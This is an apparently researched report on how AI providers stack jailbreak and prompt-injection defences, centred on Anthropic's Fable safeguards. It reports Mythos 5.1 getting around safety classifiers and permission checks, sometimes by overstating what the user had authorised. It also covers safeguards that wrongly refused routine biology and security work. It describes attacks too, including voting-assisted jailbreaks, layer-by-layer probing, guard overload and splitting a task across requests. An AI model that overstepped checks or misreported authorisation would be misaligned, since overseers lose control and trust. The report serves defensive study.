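Some of this applies to jailbreak defences. For example, a likelihood filter that runs after datamarking would measure the marks as well as the message, so it should run on the original prompt. But the rule about preserving the user's request depends on the user being trustworthy. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and a check that re-reads the response in a fresh context works partly because that context excludes the attacker's wording.

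### A defence that could not reach the data

Layers can also fail together because of an ordinary software fault. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences that protect an AI agent's long-term memory from planted falsehoods. In the stacked version, each defence wrapped the next. One of them, which filters memories as the agent retrieves them, was written to access the memory store directly. It failed on every question because another defence was in the way.

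Bhowmik fixed the fault before the main tests. It was easy to notice because it caused an error each time, but a silent failure could have passed for a valid result. An earlier version of the code silently treated text as safe if a check's call to its language model still failed after several retries. The current version stops the run instead.

A developer can look for such faults by testing the assembled stack with inputs that a particular layer should block, then checking the logs to confirm that this layer ran and blocked them. The final response alone can't confirm this, because another layer may have blocked the same input.

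Once the fault was fixed, the four defences together caused no detectable loss of accuracy on harmless conversations and used 4.5% more tokens. This is much better than the result for Chen and colleagues' four-layer stack, but Bhowmik's defences rarely intervened. Two never blocked anything, and a third blocked 3 of 750 messages in each run. The experiment included no attacks, so it does not show how the stack behaves when its layers intervene often.

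Accuracy also did not fully measure how often the retrieval filter removed relevant memories. Used alone, the filter withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. A review of 50 removed memories found good reason to remove only 2. Another 26 were relevant to the question and there was no good reason to remove them, but the removal turned a correct answer into a wrong one in only 3 cases.

### When voting helps the attacker

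SmoothLLM, the voting defence described earlier, relies on small changes to a prompt breaking an attack but leaving the model's refusals intact. On some models, these changes may break the refusals more easily than the attack.

Suppose a model always refuses a certain attack prompt as written, but answers 70% of copies with a few characters changed. If the defence sends the model five such copies, at least three will produce harmful answers about 84% of the time. The system then returns one of those answers, so an attack that always failed without the defence now usually succeeds.

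Alotaibi and Ahmed found signs of this on Llama-2. The prompts that their search had developed against voting succeeded more often with voting than without it, though the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Of these 100 prompts, 23 worked only with voting and 12 worked only without it. Prompts developed against the undefended model succeeded at almost the same rate with voting (17%) as without it (15%).

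The refusals also fit the explanation. Undefended Llama-2 refused 70 of the 100 final prompts from the search against it. With voting, it refused only 4 of the 100 final prompts from the search against voting. The attacker obtained a behaviour only with voting in place in 37 cases, and in 32 of these the undefended model had refused. But the two searches produced different prompts, which could account for much of the difference.

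Voting helped on Vicuna even with prompts developed against voting, which succeeded 60% of the time with it and 74% without it. On Llama-2, voting also stopped every prompt with an added string of machine-generated text, the type of attack it was designed for. Voting can also make a model less useful. Together with a safety prompt, it probably caused most of the unexpected refusals in the Vicuna stack.

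A developer could prevent voting from replacing a refusal with a harmful answer by also running the original prompt, and returning the model's response to it only if the model answers most of the altered copies. Voting could then only block a response. This would require one more run of the model for each request.

### What a refusal reveals

A layer that only blocks can still give the attacker information. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that a layer-by-layer attack succeeded 71% of the time against a stack where conventional attacks had a 0% success rate.

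They advise developers not to reveal which layer blocked a request, and to make all refusals have the same format and take the same time. They also recommend keeping the models used as filters in a product strictly separate from publicly available models, and testing with attacks designed to get past several layers.

Uniform refusals have two drawbacks. An input guard can normally refuse before the model has written anything, so to hide the guard's role the developer must delay the refusal or let the model write an answer that nobody will see. Users whose harmless requests are refused also lose a clue about why.

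It is uncertain how much protection this provides. McKenzie and colleagues consider the information critical to their result. In the experiment on Qwen, hiding the replies altogether made little difference, but the attacker was a small model that had no information about which defences it faced.

### Guards as targets

Each guard model added to a stack is another language model that reads the attacker's text, so it too may follow instructions in that text. If an attacker misleads a guard that can only block, the stack is no weaker than it would be without that guard, and the added risk is mainly to the service's availability.

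*From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that attackers can overload the guard models of AI agents, and that a system loses its guard's protection if it lets content through when the guard runs out of resources. A developer can instead block everything the guard hasn't checked, but an overload will then shut out ordinary users. Under this policy, each guard's failures to respond add to the stack's false refusals even without an attack, as its wrong verdicts do.

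Attackers can also try to make a safeguard reject other people's requests. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a form of denial of service that exploits false positives. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) lists provoking false alarms on harmless inputs as an attacker strategy.

Someone who controls only their own messages to a chatbot can generally get only their own requests blocked. The danger is greater when one person can influence text that goes into other users' requests, such as a shared prompt template or document. Developers can restrict who may edit such text and watch for sudden rises in refusals of ordinary requests.

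If any layer can block a request, an attacker can cause a refusal by triggering only the most sensitive one. The multi-turn defence by Ma and colleagues would prolong the effect, because after one refusal it refuses every later message in the conversation.

### Does a new system prompt upset a probe?

The internal state that an activation probe reads depends on the system prompt as well as the user's message. Adding a safety instruction might therefore make the probe's threshold wrong, even if the probe itself doesn't change. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by changing the system prompt while keeping a safety probe's threshold fixed. This problem did not arise in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack because the probes read the prompt under the model's default system prompt, even when a safety prompt was also in use.

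There is good evidence that safety prompts shift a model's internal state. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave eight small chat models 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, with and without three safety prompts. They matched the questions closely, for example pairing one about disposing of evidence with one about disposing of recyclable materials.

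The models' internal states for harmful and harmless questions were already separated without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably improve the separation. It moved the states for both groups in similar directions, generally towards refusal. On Llama-2, one safety prompt raised the share of harmless questions the model refused from 4% to 21%.

The formula for a linear probe shows why such a shift could matter. If the safety prompt adds the same vector s to the activations aₜ for every request, the probe's score before conversion to a probability becomes

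w · (aₜ + s) + b = (w · aₜ + b) + w · s

Every score moves by the same amount, w · s. The probe still ranks requests in the same order, but a fixed threshold now divides them at a different point. For example, if w · s is 2, a harmless request's harm probability rises from 2% to 13%, so a threshold of 10% will block it. If w · s is −2, a harmful request's probability falls from 50% to 12%, so a threshold of 20% will miss it. The direction and size of the change depend on the probe and prompt. Real shifts also vary from request to request, so the ranking may get worse too.

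Refusals behave in much the same way. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal distribution. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more of both.

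The kind of system prompt affected c much more than d′. Average c fell from 0.553 with prompts that emphasised answering to 0.302 with prompts that emphasised refusing, and it fell in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, this change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More precise instructions also made models refuse more without reliably improving their ability to distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones. The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence for them is limited.

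Text near the user's message can affect how a probe ranks prompts as well. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added short instructions after the message and placed the probe at the end of the instructions. They measured the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An instruction to classify the message improved that chance by up to about 4 percentage points on data sets left out of the probe's training. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign".

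An instruction that only asked the model to read carefully had little effect on average, but its effect varied widely between data sets. It helped on two, while on another the figure fell from 83% to 63%. David and Fomin, who work for the security company Zenity, treat the added text as part of the monitor, so their results do not show what happens to a finished probe when someone changes the prompt around it.

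An attacker's text can distort an internal harm score. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, wrapping harmful requests in jailbreak framings raised the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully from 5% to 27%, and the score became worse at separating harmful from harmless requests. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts, a filter using this score would have stopped 42.5% of the wrapped attacks that failed anyway, but only 14.8% of those that succeeded.

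A monitor can also change how the model behaves. The researchers obtained that score by inserting a short learned sequence into the system prompt. The sequence switched the model from refusing to answering, or the reverse, on 7.5% of prompts, but they found no significant change in attack success. They generated all the answers in their main results without the sequence.

The closest test of a fixed threshold under a new prompt comes from a field other than safety monitoring. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) examines systems that answer a question only when the model seems confident enough. The researchers set a threshold to keep the error risk at or below 10%. When they changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the risk rose to 20.3%. Changing to a formal style left it at 7.8%. A developer may therefore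 need to test a prompt change to find out whether it breaks the calibration. Resetting the threshold for the reasoning prompt cut the share of questions answered from 67.4% to 36.0%.

The protected model's system prompt can change the responses that an output guard has to judge, even though it does not change the internal state of a separate guard model, which has its own instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts shifted responses between full answers, refusals, requests for clarification and limited help. A guard calibrated mainly on full answers and plain refusals might make more mistakes on requests for clarification and limited help.

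It is safest to assume that the probe needs recalibrating whenever the system prompt changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* gives similar advice for new data. It found that probes could keep much of their ranking ability on a model's successors, but that a threshold set on one data set failed on another. The developer should score harmless requests with the new prompt in place, reset the threshold, and then measure how many attacks the probe still catches.

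Alternatively, the probe can read the user's message in a separate pass under a system prompt that never changes. Later edits to the product's instructions then don't affect the probe, but the model has to process every message twice, which loses much of the saving in computation that makes probes attractive.

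## How do AI companies combine layers in deployed models?

Anthropic runs an activation probe on all traffic to its Claude Fable models and passes whatever the probe flags to a separate classifier. When the system blocks a request, a weaker model usually answers it instead. These runtime checks supplement the model's safety training and, on Anthropic's chat service claude.ai, a system prompt with safety instructions.

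Other companies use similar components. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by authority, as described earlier, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers activation probes for Google's models. Anthropic's documents on Fable are especially useful because they describe how a request passes through several layers and give some results for individual layers.

### The stack around Claude Fable

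Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Vetted organisations can apply for Claude Mythos, while anyone can use Claude Fable, which has extra safeguards against misuse in fields such as hacking and biology. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the November versions follow the same arrangement.

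| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Before release | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests |
| System prompt | At the start of a claude.ai conversation | Adds safety instructions |
| Activation probe | During every request | Escalates suspicious traffic |
| Classifier | After the probe flags something | Decides, together with the probe's verdict, whether to block |
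| Fallback | After a block | Passes the request to a weaker Claude model |
| Review of stored traffic | Afterwards | Looks for patterns of misuse |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this layered approach defence in depth. No single mechanism is perfect, but Anthropic considers the model very difficult to misuse when all the mechanisms are in place.

To train the hacking classifier, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and added attacks written by its own automated systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the training data favoured long agentic tasks because these allow large-scale abuse. On one benchmark of hacking ability, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The model can therefore do some work on a dangerous task before the system stops it.

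Anthropic also sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and plainly dangerous ones score about 90. If it blocks everything above 30, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 20 points will let through requests that would have scored between 30 and 50, most of them harmless. The dangerous requests will still score about 70 and stay blocked, but the same jailbreak would let them through if the threshold were 75.

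Anthropic thinks the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this minor kind, which reaches the margin but not the most harmful behaviour. The margin gives much less protection against a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the prompt and response together

Anthropic modelled this design on its Constitutional Classifiers, which are named after a constitution, a set of rules that distinguish allowed content from forbidden content. Developers use the rules to write training data for the classifier, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes.

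The first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. An attacker could evade them by dividing the harmful content between the prompt and the response. In the earlier example of dangerous chemicals renamed as foods, the prompt can look like a word game and the response like a recipe.

Write x for the prompt and y for the response. Separate classifiers block an exchange if

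f(x) > τ₁ or g(y) > τ₂

where f and g are their scores and τ₁ and τ₂ their thresholds. Lowering the thresholds is a poor remedy, because a classifier strict enough to block a response that looks like a recipe will also block real recipes. The exchange classifier in the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), calculates a single score h(x, y) instead. It can give a high score to a combination whose parts would each score low.

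An exchange classifier processes more text than one that reads a single message, and it has to keep updating its assessment as the response grows. Running it on all traffic would take a lot of compute, so the successor uses a cascade in which a lightweight check examines everything and a more compute-intensive one examines only what the first flags. Anthropic uses the same two-stage arrangement for Fable.

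### What a cascade saves and what it misses

The average cost of a two-stage cascade per request is

C = c₁ + e·c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ the cost of the expensive one and e the share of traffic that the first check escalates. If the expensive check costs 20 times as much and receives 5% of traffic, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 times the cost of the cheap check. Running the expensive check on everything would cost ten times as much as the cascade.

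The saving has a price, because an attack that the cheap check clears never reaches the second stage. If the first stage clears a share m₁ of attacks and the second clears a share m₂ of those it receives, the cascade misses

m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂

If the first stage of a cascade misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those passed to it, about 6.9% get through. Even a perfect second stage would not catch the 2% missed by the first. If either layer could block a request alone and the layers failed independently, the same miss rates would let only 0.1% through.

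The second stage mainly reduces false refusals. If the probe flags 5% of harmless requests and the classifier wrongly confirms 2% of those, the system blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. A developer can therefore make the probe very sensitive, since most of its false alarms use extra computing time without causing a refusal. Escalating 10% of traffic instead of 5% would raise average compute use in the example from 2 to 3.

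This is the same structure as the gate that switched off the hardening in an earlier section, but the result is milder. The model's safety training and any system prompt still apply to a request that Fable's probe clears. Anthropic also combines the classifier's output with the probe's, so the classifier doesn't determine the decision alone.

A probe reads the internal state of one model, so a developer can't simply move it to the next model. For a public test on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reused the classifier built for Fable 5 but had to train a new probe on the same data.

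### What the system prompt adds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives separate results for the claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic tested the model with and without the prompt while the runtime checks were off, using requests that covered 16 policy areas in seven languages.

| Model | Harmful responses, no system prompt | Harmful responses, claude.ai prompt | False refusals, no system prompt | False refusals, claude.ai prompt |
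|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The prompt reduced Fable 5.1's harmful responses by about 91% and caused about one false refusal in every 300 harmless requests. With the prompt, the model also handled 94% of long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately throughout, up from 60%.

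These gains are much larger than those in GuardianAgentBench, where safety instructions barely changed the scores of leading models. One possible reason is that Anthropic writes its prompt to address each model's known weaknesses. For example, before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic noticed that the model gave detailed advice on illegal drugs to users who seemed likely to take them anyway. Anthropic added an instruction to withhold doses, timings and combinations but still provide information that could save a life. Fable 5's results on claude.ai improved significantly.

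Of the three models, Fable 5.1 gave the largest number of harmful responses without the claude.ai system prompt and the smallest number with it. Someone who tested only claude.ai would not have noticed that the underlying model was weaker. This matters for developers who build on the model, because they don't get that prompt automatically. Anthropic encourages them to add safeguards in their own system prompts.

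The single requests in the table are weak evidence of resistance to jailbreaks, because nobody revised them to get past the prompt. They also cover many everyday harms that Fable's special classifiers don't target. Those classifiers focus on hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of competing frontier models. For a question about drug doses, protection comes mostly from the model's training and system prompt.

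### When a weaker model answers

Anthropic argues in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience for users than a refusal. Answering with Opus 4.8 also limits what an attacker gains. Fable's classifiers fired so consistently on hacking tests that Fable's results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8, which was already publicly available.

Anthropic tells users when a fallback happens. This helps honest users understand why an answer is poor, but it also shows an attacker that a classifier has fired. McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to hide this kind of signal.

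Falling back to a weaker model works less well against indirect prompt injection, because a weaker model may be more likely to obey the attacker. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on 40 coding scenarios, using an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports that 56.87% of the attempts succeeded when no probe for injected instructions was running.

Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and Fable answered 2,826 itself. The attack succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered. By these figures, it worked on roughly 89% of them.

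This doesn't prove that Fable would have resisted the same attacks, because the classifier may have diverted the most effective ones to the fallback model. On a different benchmark of prompt injections, attacks succeeded at almost the same rate through the fallback model (1 of 1,653) as against Fable directly (4 of 5,471).

The fallback can also answer requests that the protected model would have refused. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with fallback was slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. The weaker models had answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. A developer could avoid this by running the stronger model first and using the fallback only if the stronger model doesn't refuse, although some requests would then need both models.

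### A separate probe for injected instructions

The same coding tests give one of the clearest measurements of a single layer in a deployed stack. Anthropic added a probe that inspects the results of the agent's tools before the model acts on them. Gray Swan used two versions of its attacker and had trained the stronger one for longer on more varied attacks.

| Attacker against Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no probe | Successful attempts, with probe | Scenarios broken, no probe | Scenarios broken, with probe |
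|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger version | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

Against either version of the attacker, the probe stopped a little over three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But against the stronger version, it raised the number of protected scenarios by only two, because the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. A company that counts blocked attempts will value this layer much more than a company that counts protected scenarios. Anthropic regards the test as unusually favourable to the attacker, who trained on the test scenarios and could keep trying without anyone noticing.

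In Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic pairs this probe with a classifier that can block the agent's actions. Anthropic says an attack would have to "defeat both independently to succeed". An attack does have to get past both, but their failures aren't necessarily independent. The probe might miss an instruction that looks like a normal part of the user's task, and the classifier might then allow the resulting action because it looks normal too. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers can affect one another, and says it is working on the interactions it found in the coding tests.

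### Attacks spread over many requests

A runtime check can evaluate only what it receives, so an attacker may split a forbidden task into parts that look harmless. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI safeguards, did this with Fable 5.1. Its testers spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. They never got a working exploit from Fable alone, but they got four when a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

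Anthropic replies that its policy allowed the individual requests and that it expects weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. On this view, the safeguards worked, since Fable contributed little that was dangerous. The result still shows a limit of checking conversations separately. In one case, the testers spread parts of the plan over several fresh conversations, so no single conversation contained all of it until they asked Fable to run a script that combined the parts.

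Slower layers can look for such patterns afterwards. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It says it will use the data only for safety purposes, such as detecting new jailbreaks and attacks spread across many requests, and will log every time a person accesses the data.

Later review can shorten the time a jailbreak remains useful, but it can't take back an answer an attacker already has. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

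Even this layer covers only activity on Anthropic's own systems. If an attacker collects harmless-looking parts from Fable and assembles them with another company's model, the stored traffic contains only the parts.

After-the-fact monitoring can also catch the model itself getting around a check. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic reports that these and related cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and says the model was trying to complete the user's task.

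### How the stacks did in outside tests

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic gave access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and to several companies. It also ran two competitions with Gray Swan that paid people for finding jailbreaks.

| Tester | System | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Jailbreak for single questions about hacking, later extended to some steps of longer tasks |
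| Public competition | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on one task each |
| Private competition | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards | Five days to adapt one jailbreak to the final version | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

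These results, from Anthropic, show why hours of attack effort are a weak measure of protection. The institute made progress within hours, while about 1,000 hours of public effort produced only two narrow successes. Participants in the competitions couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. When the institute reported, it had not reliably got long tasks completed in full. It warned against using its times to compare the robustness of these safeguards with that of others.

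The tests also used different systems. The launch announcement cites the 1,000 hours in its account of Fable's classifiers, but according to the system card, the public competition used Opus 4.8. Only the private competition targeted Fable. The two models' safeguards were similar but not identical, because each model needs its own probe.

Anthropic's automated attacker could go back after a block and had up to 400 turns per task. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Fable 5 as a whole system resisted the attacker much better, but the two systems differ in their models as well as their safeguards. Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, after which it would have to find and repair the weakness.

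Such a repair became urgent within days of the launch. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same work, and argued that the bypass had gone no further than the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

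None of these tests shows how much each layer contributed. Anthropic tested the system prompt with the runtime checks off, while outsiders attacked all the safeguards together. The two sets of results can't be combined because the requests, attackers and definitions of success all differ. Measuring each layer's contribution would require attacking the stack with and without that layer. Outside testers would need Anthropic's help to do this, since Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with the blocking classifiers on.

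A breakdown of missed attacks by stage would also be useful, because an overall success rate can't show which stage missed them. If most get past the probe, a better second classifier will hardly help, and Anthropic should make the probe more sensitive. If the probe flags most of them and the second classifier then clears them, Anthropic should improve the classifier instead.

### Complaints from legitimate users

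The day after Fable 5's launch, Silicon Canals reported that the biology classifiers were sending routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The 30-day storage rule, a layer meant to catch attackers, also made independent testing harder because it led some of these organisations to withhold their private test questions.

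According to an early figure from Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions instead of requests, so it is not a false refusal rate. It is also an average over all users, so a virologist might see a fallback in almost every session while a novelist might never see one.

The company replied that it had blocked nearly all biology questions on purpose, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

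Professional researchers gained less from the change. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Early work on a useful medicine can therefore look like work on a poison.

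Security workers face the same problem, because defenders and attackers both look for weaknesses in software. Anthropic warns them on a help page to expect high fallback rates on Fable 5 and 5.1, even though the models can assist with routine security tasks. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code but kept blocking searches in compiled programs, which it considers more useful to attackers.

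Anthropic also relaxes the safeguards for people it has vetted, through one verification programme for the life sciences and another for cybersecurity. This lets it take into account who is making a request, which a classifier can't tell from the text. But vetting takes time and can leave people out. paddo noted in September that the life sciences programme accepted only US organisations. Membership also may not solve the problem for everyone. One commenter on the forum Hacker News, who claimed to be in the cybersecurity programme, still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks.

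The safeguards also affected work outside the fields they were meant to cover. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in areas such as physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier version of the hacking safeguards intervened. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for some of the gap. Still, because the two models have identical weights, the comparison measures the safeguards' effect on performance more directly than a count of refusals does.

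Anthropic said Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards raised 60% fewer false alarms than before, paddo reports. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 then blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic described its safeguards as equally strong. Both claims can be true if the classifiers have become better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Raising the blocking threshold alone would have reduced false alarms but missed more attacks.
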